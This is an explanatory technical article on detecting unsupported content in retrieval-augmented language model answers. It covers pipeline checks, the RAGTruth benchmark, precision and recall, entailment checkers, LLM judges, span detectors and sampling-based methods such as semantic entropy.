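# Detecting Hallucinations in Deployed Language Models and Handling Flagged Answers

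## What is a grounded answer, and where is it checked?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which produce text by predicting likely words. The text is fluent whether or not it is right. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean either content that is false or content that the documents given to the model do not support. Here it has the second meaning.

Many companies have their models answer from supplied documents, such as help pages or contracts. They usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. RAG makes invented statements rarer but does not eliminate them. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) point out in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a reader cannot tell which sentences came from the documents. So some operators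 add a detector, which is separate software that compares the answer with the source documents and labels it as supported or unsupported. A supported answer is called *grounded* or, in many papers, "faithful".

### One question, from the customer to the log

Suppose a customer asks a subscription service's support chat, "What are the rules for the free trial?" This example comes from *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a detector of the same name.

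The question usually goes first through a content filter, a classifier that looks for harmful or forbidden material, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. A question about a free trial passes this check. In Amazon's cloud service, a question that fails gets a preset message instead of an answer from the model, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

The next step, *retrieval*, finds four sentences in the company's documents: (1) Only the free-trial plan is eligible for a promotional extension. (2) Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation. (3) The trial lasts 14 days. (4) Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

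In the *generation* step, the model receives the question and those sentences and writes an answer. In the example, it writes that the policy applies to all users, verification is not required, the trial lasts 14 days, verified new users can get one seven-day extension, and the trial includes priority email support.

The *output check* comes next and uses two kinds of software. The content filter runs again, now on the answer, and finds nothing, because a polite paragraph about a free trial contains nothing harmful. The groundedness check compares the answer with the four retrieved sentences and finds a good deal wrong. It can only run at this point because it needs a finished answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* has the same layout, with content safety before the model, document filtering during retrieval, and fact checking after the model.

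If the detector's score crosses a set threshold, the system flags the answer. In the *decision* step, a rule determines whether the system blocks the answer, repairs it, attaches a warning, asks the customer a question or passes the case to an employee. *Delivery* is what the customer then sees.

Last, the system writes a *log* of the question, the passages, the answer, the scores and the action. An operator can also run a check only to log its results, without affecting customers. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls this detect mode. Logs matter because the fault may have occurred before the system wrote the answer. *RECTIFY* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing RAG answers after an evaluator has scored them. The tool examines retrieval before grounding, because a verdict on faithfulness is hard to interpret when the search step has returned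 weak or noisy passages.

### Grounded, true and relevant

A grounded answer can be false, and an answer that is both grounded and true can still be useless. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* gives an example in which the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and the user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" is relevant because it addresses the question, but it is ungrounded. "The capital of UK is London" is grounded but irrelevant.

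Both of those answers can be judged from the source and the question, but truth depends on the world outside the documents. Suppose the subscription service cut its trial to seven days last month and nobody updated the help page. The answer "the trial lasts 14 days" is then fully grounded but false, and comparing it with the help page will not reveal the error. In *K-FinHallu* (2026), a field test of a deployed Korean financial service, human assessors recorded outdated reference documents as one kind of error.

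An answer can also be true but ungrounded. If the model replies that the capital of Japan is Tokyo, formerly Edo, the former name is correct but appears nowhere in the source. AWS counts any such new information as ungrounded. How strict to be depends on the use. This rule seems pedantic for the history of Tokyo but more reasonable for a detail like priority email support. Yu and colleagues argue that the retrieved documents have to be the authority on such details, because they differ between plans and change over time, which makes what the model learned in training poor evidence.

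Relevance needs its own check because a vague answer is easy to ground. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a Google benchmark, gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell. The benchmark disqualifies such replies before it scores grounding.

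### Contradicting the source and adding to it

The free-trial answer contains two kinds of error. It contradicts the documents by saying that the policy applies to all users and that verification isn't required. It also adds priority email support, which the documents don't mention. A checker can cite the sentence that refutes a contradiction, but to flag an addition it has to search all the passages and find no support.

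The technical names for this distinction are used inconsistently. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) calls a contradiction of the context *intrinsic* and content that the context cannot verify *extrinsic*. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "intrinsic" in the same way, for example for a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reports an approval. But it uses "extrinsic" for content that is inconsistent with training data or reality. "Contradiction" and "addition" are safer words because "extrinsic" has these two meanings.

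Some errors are hard to place under either. In another of AWS's examples, a bank's fee list gives 23.99% as the charge for late credit card payments, but the model gives it as the card's transaction charge. The result is ungrounded because the model has attached a number from the source to the wrong fee.

Some sentences, such as greetings and questions to the customer, need no support. They are common in customer service chats. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), who studied such chats at four large brands, criticize existing detectors for having no way to handle these sentences.

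### Whole answers, claims and spans

A detector can evaluate the whole answer at once or in smaller pieces. A *claim* is a single factual statement, small enough to check by itself. A *span* is a marked stretch of words within the answer. The free-trial answer contains five claims. The sources contradict two, support two, and contain nothing about the fifth. A whole-answer detector would return only a low score, so an employee reviewing the case would have to find the three claims the sources don't support.

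Both Yu and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues fail a whole answer if a single claim in it lacks support. The rule is sensible, but it makes the error rate much higher for whole answers than for individual claims or sentences. If one claim in twenty were unsupported and the errors fell at random, 40% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one unsupported claim (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) uses a sample of 600 answers, half of them faulty by design, in which only 534 of the 4,191 sentences, about 13%, contain unsupported content.

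Faulty claims may be concentrated in a few answers, so *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) measures both the share of faulty claims and the share of faulty answers. A "hallucination rate" means very little without a unit, such as claims or answers.

### RAGTruth, the standard test

Much of the research on these detectors relies on one dataset, *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024). It contains 17,790 responses, one from each of six language models to each of 2,965 inputs. The models had three tasks: answering an everyday question from three web passages, writing an overview of a restaurant or nightlife venue from its Yelp data, and summarizing a news article.

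Two paid annotators independently marked the unsupported spans in every response, with a third review where they differed considerably. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans, so even trained people find it harder to locate an error than to tell whether there is one. They also labeled each span as either a conflict with the source or baseless information, and as either evident or subtle. In one response about ultrasound scans, the model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures." The source passage gives that range for good pictures, but weeks 24 to 30 for the best ones. True statements that the source doesn't support also count as hallucinations, such as a remark that a restaurant takes credit cards when the data contain nothing on payment. An extra label lets other researchers leave these out.

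Unsupported content appeared in 43.1% of all responses, including 68.6% of the venue overviews but only 29.1% of the answers to questions. A detector could therefore beat guessing on this dataset just by recognizing venue overviews. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns of this kind of artifact.

Most published scores come from the test set, 450 inputs with six responses each. Of those 2,700 responses, 943 contain unsupported content, or 34.9%.

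The responses in RAGTruth come from six models, all from 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2, and Mistral 7B. By the counts in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), Mistral 7B and the two smaller Llama models produced 684 of the faulty test responses, nearly three-quarters of the total. Niu and colleagues put GPT-4's rate on the test set at 9.3%. They also found that detectors catch evident errors more readily than subtle ones, so if current models make fewer obvious errors, RAGTruth scores will overstate how well a detector works on their answers. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a benchmark's relevance depends on the models it draws on.

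RAGTruth's labels are also incomplete. When other researchers annotated 408 of the test responses again, the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed the whole test split and report 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels contain. Their method deserves some caution because a language model chose which responses the human reviewers rechecked. The tenfold rise in the smaller set, however, came from two independent annotators. Researchers still use RAGTruth because they lack a replacement. As of June 2026, *CORTEX* (2026) found no other public RAG benchmark with human-marked spans fine enough for testing detectors word by word.

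### How to score a detector

Mulakkayala and colleagues at Leiden University trained a detector on RAGTruth and ran it on the 2,700 test responses. These counts come from the best of their five training runs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains unsupported content | 740 | 203 | 943 |
| Contains none | 176 | 1,581 | 1,757 |
| Total | 916 | 1,784 | 2,700 |

*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are faulty, here 740 of 916, or 80.8%. *Recall* is the share of faulty responses that are flagged, here 740 of 943, or 78.5%. Many papers combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which here is 79.6%. The *base rate* is the share of all responses that are faulty, here 943 of 2,700, or 34.9%. Precision depends on the base rate, and a larger share of the same detector's flags would be false alarms if faulty responses were rarer.

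Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a detector's quality. This detector scores 86%, but software that never flagged anything would score 65%.

This detector only answers yes or no. Most others produce a score, and someone has to choose a *threshold*, the cutoff score for raising a flag. That choice trades missed errors against false alarms. In the second stage of the Leiden study, for example, a language model rates every claim in the flagged responses from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (supported). The researchers could match 6,921 claims to the human annotations, which mark 1,206 of them as unsupported. Flagging every claim that scores below 0.50 gives a precision of 40.1% and a recall of 85.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 produces fewer flags, which raises precision to 46.4% but reduces recall to 78.9%. Raising it to 0.90 increases recall to 91.0%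 but lowers precision to 33.1%.

*AUROC* measures how well a detector ranks items, regardless of the threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen unsupported item a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The claim checker scores 0.881.

A checker can rank claims well without its scores being reliable as probabilities. If a checker is *calibrated*, then about 10% of the claims to which it gives a 10% chance of being supported should turn out to be supported. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that their score is not a calibrated probability. Their checker gave 2,050 claims less than a 10% chance of support, so more than 90% of them should have been unsupported, but human annotators labeled only 46% as unsupported. Errors that the annotators missed may explain part of the gap, but an operator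 who read the score as a probability would still badly overestimate how often a flagged claim is wrong.

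## How does software compare an answer with its source documents?

Many detectors read only the source documents, the finished answer, and usually the question. They don't need access to the model that wrote the answer, so they work on any model's output. As before, a hallucination is content that the documents do not support, even if it is true.

Matching words is a poor way to check whether a source supports an answer. The free-trial answer says that verification is not required, which contradicts the source's statement that new users must verify their identity, yet the two share a key word. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) tested a checker that only looks for names in a summary that do not occur in the article. Its balanced accuracy was 56.8%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of supported texts that a checker passes and the share of unsupported texts that it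 flags, so guessing scores 50%.

### Entailment models

Researchers borrowed a task called natural language inference, in which a model takes a passage and a statement and gives a probability for each of three verdicts: the passage entails (implies) the statement, contradicts it, or leaves it open. For example, the passage "The trial lasts 14 days" entails "The trial is two weeks long," contradicts "The trial is one month long," and leaves open "The trial includes email support." A groundedness check counts both contradicted and open statements as unsupported.

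Large training sets exist for this task, but they consist mostly of sentence pairs, and models trained on them did badly on whole documents. In one of Laban and colleagues' examples, a model given a whole article and a three-sentence summary outputs a probability of 0.91 that the article entails the summary, although nothing in the article supports the third sentence. SummaC instead splits both texts into sentences and runs the model on every pair, which makes twelve comparisons for the four article sentences and three summary sentences. It keeps the highest entailment probability for each summary sentence, here 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, and averages them to get 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, the summary would score 0.985.

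How much this helps depends on the entailment model. With one model, comparing single summary sentences with two-sentence blocks of the article raised balanced accuracy from 56.4% to 71.2%. With another, which was also trained on a fact-checking dataset, the same change raised it only from 72.1% to 72.5%. A second version of SummaC uses all the scores for a summary sentence instead of just the highest. It sorts them into 50 bins and learns a weight for each bin from 10,000 automatically generated examples. This version reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%.

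AlignScore, a 2023 model described in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024), relied on broader training. Its developers converted datasets from seven language tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification, into 4.7 million training pairs, each containing a context and a claim. The model scores each sentence of an answer against chunks of the source about 350 tokens long (tokens are the words and word pieces that a model reads). Like SummaC, it keeps the highest score for each sentence and averages those scores.

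AlignScore handles small changes to names and numbers poorly. Wang and colleagues changed "Marie Louise" to "Mari Louze" in a correct claim about Napoleon's wife, and the score barely fell, from 0.99 to 0.97. When they removed the comma from "2,000 ft" in a correct claim about a mountain range, the score dropped from 0.98 to 0.02. They then cleaned the training data, used only about a tenth of it, and added examples with altered names and numbers. The retrained model scored the claim with the misspelled name 0.44 and the claim without the comma 0.86. Its average AUROC over four benchmarks was 83.1%, compared with 79.6% for AlignScore.

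*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) addresses two other weaknesses: checking statements that contain several facts, and checking facts that follow only from several source sentences combined. It uses language models to write training examples with these difficulties. One model splits a claim into facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when combined. For example, "The trial starts on 1 May" and "The trial lasts 14 days" together support the fact that the trial ends on 15 May. GPT-4 then writes a document that includes all the sentences and supports the claim, and another version that leaves out one sentence and usually no longer supports it. A second batch of examples starts from real documents and deletes their sentences one at a time.

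This produced 14,000 examples, and the researchers added 21,000 more from an existing inference dataset. The best MiniCheck model has 770 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Across ten datasets with human labels, it scored 74.7% in balanced accuracy, compared with 70.4% for AlignScore and 75.3% for GPT-4.

### Combining the scores

To check a long answer claim by claim, software splits it into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, finds evidence for it, scores it, and combines the scores. If e(p, c) is the entailment score of passage p for claim c, the usual score for a claim is the highest that any of the k passages gives it:

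support(c) = max { e(p₁, c), e(p₂, c), …, e(pₖ, c) }

The score for an answer with n claims is then either the mean or the minimum:

mean = [support(c₁) + support(c₂) + … + support(cₙ)] / n

minimum = min { support(c₁), support(c₂), …, support(cₙ) }

Suppose an answer has four claims that score 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.10. The mean is about 0.71, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.7 even though one claim has almost no support. If the software uses the minimum instead, the answer scores 0.10 and fails. One low score also lowers the mean less in a longer answer. Adding six claims at 0.90 each would raise this answer's mean to 0.82.

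The minimum has the opposite problem, because a single scoring mistake is enough to flag a good answer. If a checker wrongly fails 3% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag 26% of fully supported answers with ten claims and 46% of those with twenty. SummaC and AlignScore use the mean, while the all-or-nothing rule of Yu and colleagues amounts to using the minimum. The minimum is the better choice for a support chat where one wrong fee or deadline is harmful, but the operator has to set its threshold using answers of realistic length.

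Taking the highest score over passages can also let invented claims through. If a checker mistakenly finds support in 1% of irrelevant passages, an invented claim checked against 20 of them has an 18% chance of passing. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) still uses this rule, scoring a claim by its best match among all the retrieved documents. It measures similarity of meaning instead of entailment, which takes less computation, but a claim and its denial can score as very similar.

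### Where splitting goes wrong

One sentence in the free-trial documents reads, "Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation." If an answer repeats this sentence and the software splits it at the comma, the second claim starts with "they", and the checker cannot determine who must verify their identity. Splitters therefore usually instruct a language model to replace pronouns with the nouns they stand for. The prompt in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) also lets the model skip a sentence if readers would probably disagree about what it refers to.

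Language models now split answers into claims fairly well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 split claims and found 13 that made no sense without their context and one that misstated the original. *VetScore* (2026), on veterinary answers, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments. Five of these were small shifts in meaning, which are harder to notice than an unclear pronoun. Splitting can easily drop a condition. *Clarify, Then Focus* (2026), on the analysis of customer conversations, gives the example "after I move". Without that phrase, a request to cancel after moving becomes a request to cancel now.

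The main reason to split sentences into separate claims is that a source may support only part of a sentence. Tang and colleagues give an example from a summary of an interview. The sentence says that some airlines consider weather and labor problems to be outside their control, and that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagrees only about labor. About weather he says, "I understand." The sentence therefore contains four facts, three of them supported, and a checker that scores it as a whole may well accept it. Splitting exposes the unsupported fact, that experts disagree about weather, only if the splitter separates weather from labor. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system repeatedly left such compound statements whole and then accepted them on partial evidence.

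Researchers also have not agreed on how much information a claim should contain. In a comparison reported in *Molecular Facts* (2024), the average biography yielded from 20.2 to 32.9 claims, depending on the splitting method. If one claim were false and the rest scored perfectly, the mean score for the same text would be 0.95 with the method that produced the fewest claims and 0.97 with the one that produced the most. Some methods also repeat information across claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that no tested method produced a claim stating only that Alfred Hitchcock died. Each added the date or the place, so a wrong date can make a claim false even when the rest of it is right.

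The evidence that splitting improves accuracy is mixed. When Tang and colleagues split the sentences in their benchmark into facts, GPT-4 gained 0.3 points of balanced accuracy and the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4. Splitting also took two to four times as much work. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) think the results vary because studies differ in the evidence they attach to each piece. They split 399 complicated Twitter rumors into 1,169 smaller claims and asked a language model whether each rumor was true, given news articles from the time. The model's F1 was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 when every small claim came with its own human-selected evidence. When every small claim came with all the articles instead, the gain was too small to be statistically significant, and on another dataset the same method reduced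 F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

However, the gain to 0.627 is an upper bound, because the researchers also told the model which of the small claims were true. When they gave it the selected evidence without those labels, F1 was 0.549, slightly worse than without splitting.

### Claims that need two passages

The free-trial answer's claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension is correct, but no single sentence in the documents fully supports it. One sentence says that eligible users may request the extension, and another defines who is eligible. A strict entailment model gives each sentence a low score, so the highest score is low and the system flags a claim that the documents support. A lenient model gives the sentence about the extension a high score, but it would do the same if the search step had never found the eligibility rule.

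For *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built 4,026 test cases from questions that require facts from more than one passage. They removed a necessary passage in some cases and changed the answer in others. A checker had to classify the passages as supporting the answer, refuting it or being insufficient. Averaging an entailment model's scores over the passages gave an F1 of 0.652, GPT-4o as a judge reached 0.728, and SURE-RAG reached 0.908. SURE-RAG uses the same entailment model but passes a summary of all its scores, including the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the amount of disagreement, to a small classifier.

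A model trained to read all the passages joined together did almost as well, at 0.889, so an operator can fix much of the problem by scoring passages together. The result may not hold for ordinary errors. On HaluBench, a more general hallucination benchmark, SURE-RAG's F1 for unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given the documents, the answer and instructions for checking the answer against the documents. It needs no special training. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared judges with trained checkers on four datasets of summaries. The trained checkers included HHEM, which is made by Vectara, where several of the researchers work. Every judge and checker assessed the summaries once as a whole and once claim by claim.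 The scores below are average balanced accuracies, and the judges' whole-summary scores are from the better of two prompts.

| Checker | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110 million parameters) | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| AlignScore-large (355 million) | 65.2% | 58.3% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa (355 million) | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7 billion) | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| o3-mini as judge | 72.1% | 76.2% |
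| GPT-4o as judge | 73.0% | 77.4% |

In this table, the small checkers do better with individual claims, and the large ones do better with the whole text. This may explain some of the disagreement over splitting, although the judges' prompts also differed between the two columns. Both judges are old, and a current model would probably score higher.

All of them scored poorly on FaithBench, one of the four datasets, where the best judge reached 68.8%. FaithBench has 75 articles, chosen because detectors often disagreed on them, each with ten summaries by different language models. Human annotators marked the unsupported spans in every summary and labeled each span as unwanted, benign (true but not in the article) or questionable.

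Tamber and colleagues' method, FaithJudge, gives these annotations to the judge. Before it assesses a summary, the judge reads the other nine summaries of the same article with the spans, the labels and the relevant source text. These examples show it which details of the article models tend to get wrong and how strict the annotators were. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench rose to 84.0%. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 clean ones. Adding more annotated summaries to the prompt mostly helped the judge catch more errors, but it also slightly increased false alarms.

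They did not teach it to recognize harmless additions. It passed 50 of the 84 summaries labeled benign and flagged the other 34. A vote among four judges, including o3-mini, was also less accurate than o3-mini alone.

FaithJudge is suited to ranking language models, where every model summarizes the same articles. A live system rarely has nine annotated answers for the passages it has just retrieved. A company whose customers often ask about the same few help pages could collect such answers, but Tamber and colleagues did not test that.

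### Marking the unsupported words

Another approach trains a model to label every word of the answer. Kovács and Recski (2025) built *LettuceDetect* on ModernBERT, a model that classifies text instead of writing it. LettuceDetect reads all the documents, the question and the answer together, up to 4,096 tokens, and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. It joins neighboring tokens above 0.5 into a span. It does not split the answer into claims or search for evidence.

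The researchers trained LettuceDetect on RAGTruth's human-marked spans. On the RAGTruth test set, the larger version, with 396 million parameters, finds faulty responses with a precision of 80.4% and a recall of 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo with a prompt catches 97.9% of them, but its precision is 46.9%. The comparison favors LettuceDetect because its training data came from the same annotators and six models as the test data. Since RAGTruth's labels miss many errors, some of GPT-4 Turbo's false alarms may be real errors.

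LettuceDetect's F1 for detecting whether a text contains an error is 88.5% for venue overviews, 70.2% for answers to questions and 59.7% for summaries. Locating the error is harder. F1 for this is 58.9% over all tasks, measured by the overlap between predicted and human-marked characters.

### Code and tool output

Language models increasingly answer from program code, test results and tables, and detectors trained on prose do not work well on these. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) presents 74,285 new examples built from code, developer tools' output, research papers, software documentation and Wikipedia pages. Half contain an error. A language model proposes each error as a small replacement in a correct answer, and software applies it, so the error's exact position is known. In one example, an otherwise correct line of code contains the invented function name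 `set_active_device`, and only that name is labelled as an error.

Correct code often uses functions defined in files that the detector has not seen, and those functions would look invented. So the researchers added their definitions to the evidence. They also reviewed all 2,038 code examples in the test set, with a language model's help, and removed 23.

They trained two detectors on these examples plus RAGTruth and a multilingual dataset. One is a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 that outputs the unsupported spans and the type of error. The other is a token classifier like the first LettuceDetect. The table gives their F1 scores for overlap with the true spans, alongside the score of gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model given a general prompt.

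| Source | New examples | Qwen, 2 billion | Token classifier | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 18,524 | 0.602 | 0.508 | 0.177 |
| Tool output | 11,365 | 0.719 | 0.588 | 0.331 |
| Research papers | 5,355 | 0.749 | 0.579 | 0.602 |
| Software documentation | 13,803 | 0.866 | 0.751 | 0.666 |
| Wikipedia | 25,238 | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.658 |

On code, the original LettuceDetect scored 0.172, and the best judge, a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model with a prompt written for the task, scored 0.216. Judges often marked correct new code as invented because it was not yet in the repository, which is true of any bug fix. A 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck flagged every faulty answer, but its precision was 0.50, the same as flagging every answer would achieve, because half of the answers are faulty.

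The Qwen detector had an advantage because it was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test. On RAGTruth, where models made the errors unprompted, its span F1 is only 0.574, about the same as the original LettuceDetect's. Inserted errors may be easier to locate, or RAGTruth's incomplete labels may lower the score. Either way, the 0.602 score probably overstates how well the detector would locate mistakes a coding assistant makes on its own.

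### Checking names and numbers

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, check an answer's names, numbers and noun phrases instead of its claims. For each mention, their method, EAEV, finds the most relevant stretch of the documents and computes three scores: how well the wording matches, how similar the meaning is, and whether the numbers agree. The support for a mention is roughly a weighted sum:

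support = w₁ × wording + w₂ × meaning + w₃ × numbers

The weights depend on the type of mention. They are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 for a name, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50 for a number. EAEV adds a small bonus if the evidence contains key terms from the question and applies a penalty if the evidence conflicts with the mention. It then repeats the scoring after removing the best piece of evidence, and again after stripping out punctuation, spacing or symbols. If the support score falls sharply, the match was probably a coincidence. EAEV uses these scores to create training data for a language model that copies the answer and puts tags around unsupported mentions. The published results come from that trained model.

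Jia and colleagues compared it with eleven other methods on RAGTruth, on questions that combine several Wikipedia articles, and on questions about car manuals. With Llama 2 13B as the underlying model, its average AUROC was 87.6%, compared with 84.2% for the best alternative. With two smaller models, it led by between two and three points. The repeated scoring contributed most, since leaving it out lowered AUROC by 5.5 points. These figures are for whole answers. For individual mentions on RAGTruth, the level the method is designed for, AUROC was 77% to 78%.

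For a newer model, the paper reports a precision of 87.5%, a recall of 81.6% and an F1 of 75.4%. These scores can't all be for a single class, because the F1 for a single class always lies between its precision and recall. The researchers may have averaged over classes without saying so.

An example from the EAEV paper shows a limit of checking mentions. The documents give Masherbrum's height as 7,821 meters and Khunyang Chhish's as 7,823. The answer repeats both figures correctly but concludes that Masherbrum is taller. EAEV rightly flags the answer, but it tags "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", which both agree with the documents. The mistake is in the word "taller", and a system that replaced the tagged number would turn a correct figure into a wrong one.

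### Cost, delay and explanation

The speeds below come from different hardware and different texts, so only large differences are meaningful. The two prices are for the same 13,000 checks at 2024 rates.

| Method | Cost or speed | What it leaves for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC | About 430 documents a minute | A score for each sentence, traceable to a source sentence in the simpler version |
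| MiniCheck | $0.24 | A score |
| GPT-4 as judge | $107, or $212 with splitting | A verdict and, on request, reasons |
| LettuceDetect | 30 to 60 answers a second | Marked words |
| EAEV | About 37 seconds an answer | Tagged names and numbers |

Splitting an answer into individual facts multiplies the number of comparisons. Tang and colleagues count 26 to 41 facts in biographies of 110 to 150 words. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons. A small model can run these in batches, but sending them as separate requests to a large model would be slow and expensive.

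The methods that take little compute provide little explanation. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that MiniCheck gives no reason for its verdicts and suggest splitting claims to locate the error. LettuceDetect would ideally mark "not required" in the free-trial answer. That is enough to highlight or delete the words, but repairing the claim also requires finding what the documents say instead. SummaC can identify the best-matching source sentence, which may well be the one that refutes the claim if the claim contradicts the documents. If the claim contains an invented detail, such as priority email support, the matched sentence may be on a similar topic but won't address that detail.

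A judge's output can include a reason, such as that the source requires new users to verify their identity, and an employee or a repair step can act on it directly. But the judge is also a language model, and its reasons can be wrong. In a small test by Kovács and colleagues, judges treated a truncated document as proof that a function did not exist, and some judges quoted words that were not in the answer.

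An operator can also run a method that needs little computation first, then use a more demanding one only on the responses it flags, as the Leiden study did. Rating claims in only those responses saved about two-thirds of the second method's work, but the second method never checked the faulty responses that the first one missed.

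## Can a model's internal state or inconsistency reveal an unsupported answer?

A checker that reads only text needs documents to compare the answer with. Other methods look for warning signs in the model, such as whether it gives the same answer twice or how its network processes the text. Two of these methods, SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy, need no documents, and for them "hallucination" means a false statement. For the methods that researchers tested on RAGTruth, the word still means unsupported content.

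### Sampling several answers

A language model chooses each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. After "Lionel Messi is a", nearly all the probability goes to "footballer", but after "John Smith is a", it spreads over many professions, and the model still writes one of them. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses this example to motivate a test in which the model answers again. Facts it has learned well should recur, while invented ones should vary.

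SelfCheckGPT generates 20 more answers to the same question and compares each sentence of the original answer with every new answer. The most accurate version prompts a language model to check whether each new answer supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0 and "no" as 1, and the sentence's score is the average. If 15 of the 20 answers fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.75. Versions that need less compute use an entailment model or word counts instead.

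The test used 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, mostly about people. Human annotators judged 73% of the sentences inaccurate, so random flagging would have an average precision of 73.0%. The prompt version reached 93.4% and the entailment version 92.5%, while the best measure based on GPT-3's own word probabilities reached 87.5%. However, the prompt version takes a lot of computation. The passages average eight sentences, so each passage needs about 160 prompts on top of the 20 extra passages.

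Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 extra passages with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. Even in this original test of the method, the source paragraph was better evidence than the 20 samples, raising the correlation with human ratings of whole passages from 0.78 to 0.86.

### Semantic entropy

Samples can differ in wording but agree in meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore sort the samples into groups by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the semantic entropy is:

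H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₖ ln pₖ)

Suppose we ask a model ten times how long a free trial lasts. If nine answers say 14 days and one says seven, the entropy is H = −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33. If four say 14 days, three say seven and three say 30, H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09. H ranges from 0 when all ten answers match to 2.30 when all ten differ. This version needs only the text of the answers. Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them and performs about equally well.

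The grouping can be too strict. A model answered a question about a launch date with both "1998" and "1 October 1998". The software put these in separate groups because the year doesn't entail the day, so the score wrongly marked a correct answer as uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without the grouping. But the researchers had removed the reference passages that came with some of the questions, because models made too few errors with them. The 0.790 therefore measures how well the method catches errors in answers from memory, and is weak evidence of how well it works on answers written from documents.

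SelfCheckGPT did poorly when tested directly on answers based on documents. In *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025), a paper on a detector of the same name, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC on RAGTruth was between 0.45 and 0.57, depending on the model, which is close to guessing. One likely reason is that two good summaries of an article can include different facts, so a supported statement may be missing from the other samples. Farquhar and colleagues had this problem with biographies, where a regenerated sentence might be about family one time and work the next. They split the biography into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. This works better but takes many more calls to the model.

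### Errors that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, all the samples fall into one group and H is 0, as it is for ten correct answers. For example, a model that learned in training that a company's trial lasts 30 days could easily repeat that figure every time, even if it is wrong. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such errors.

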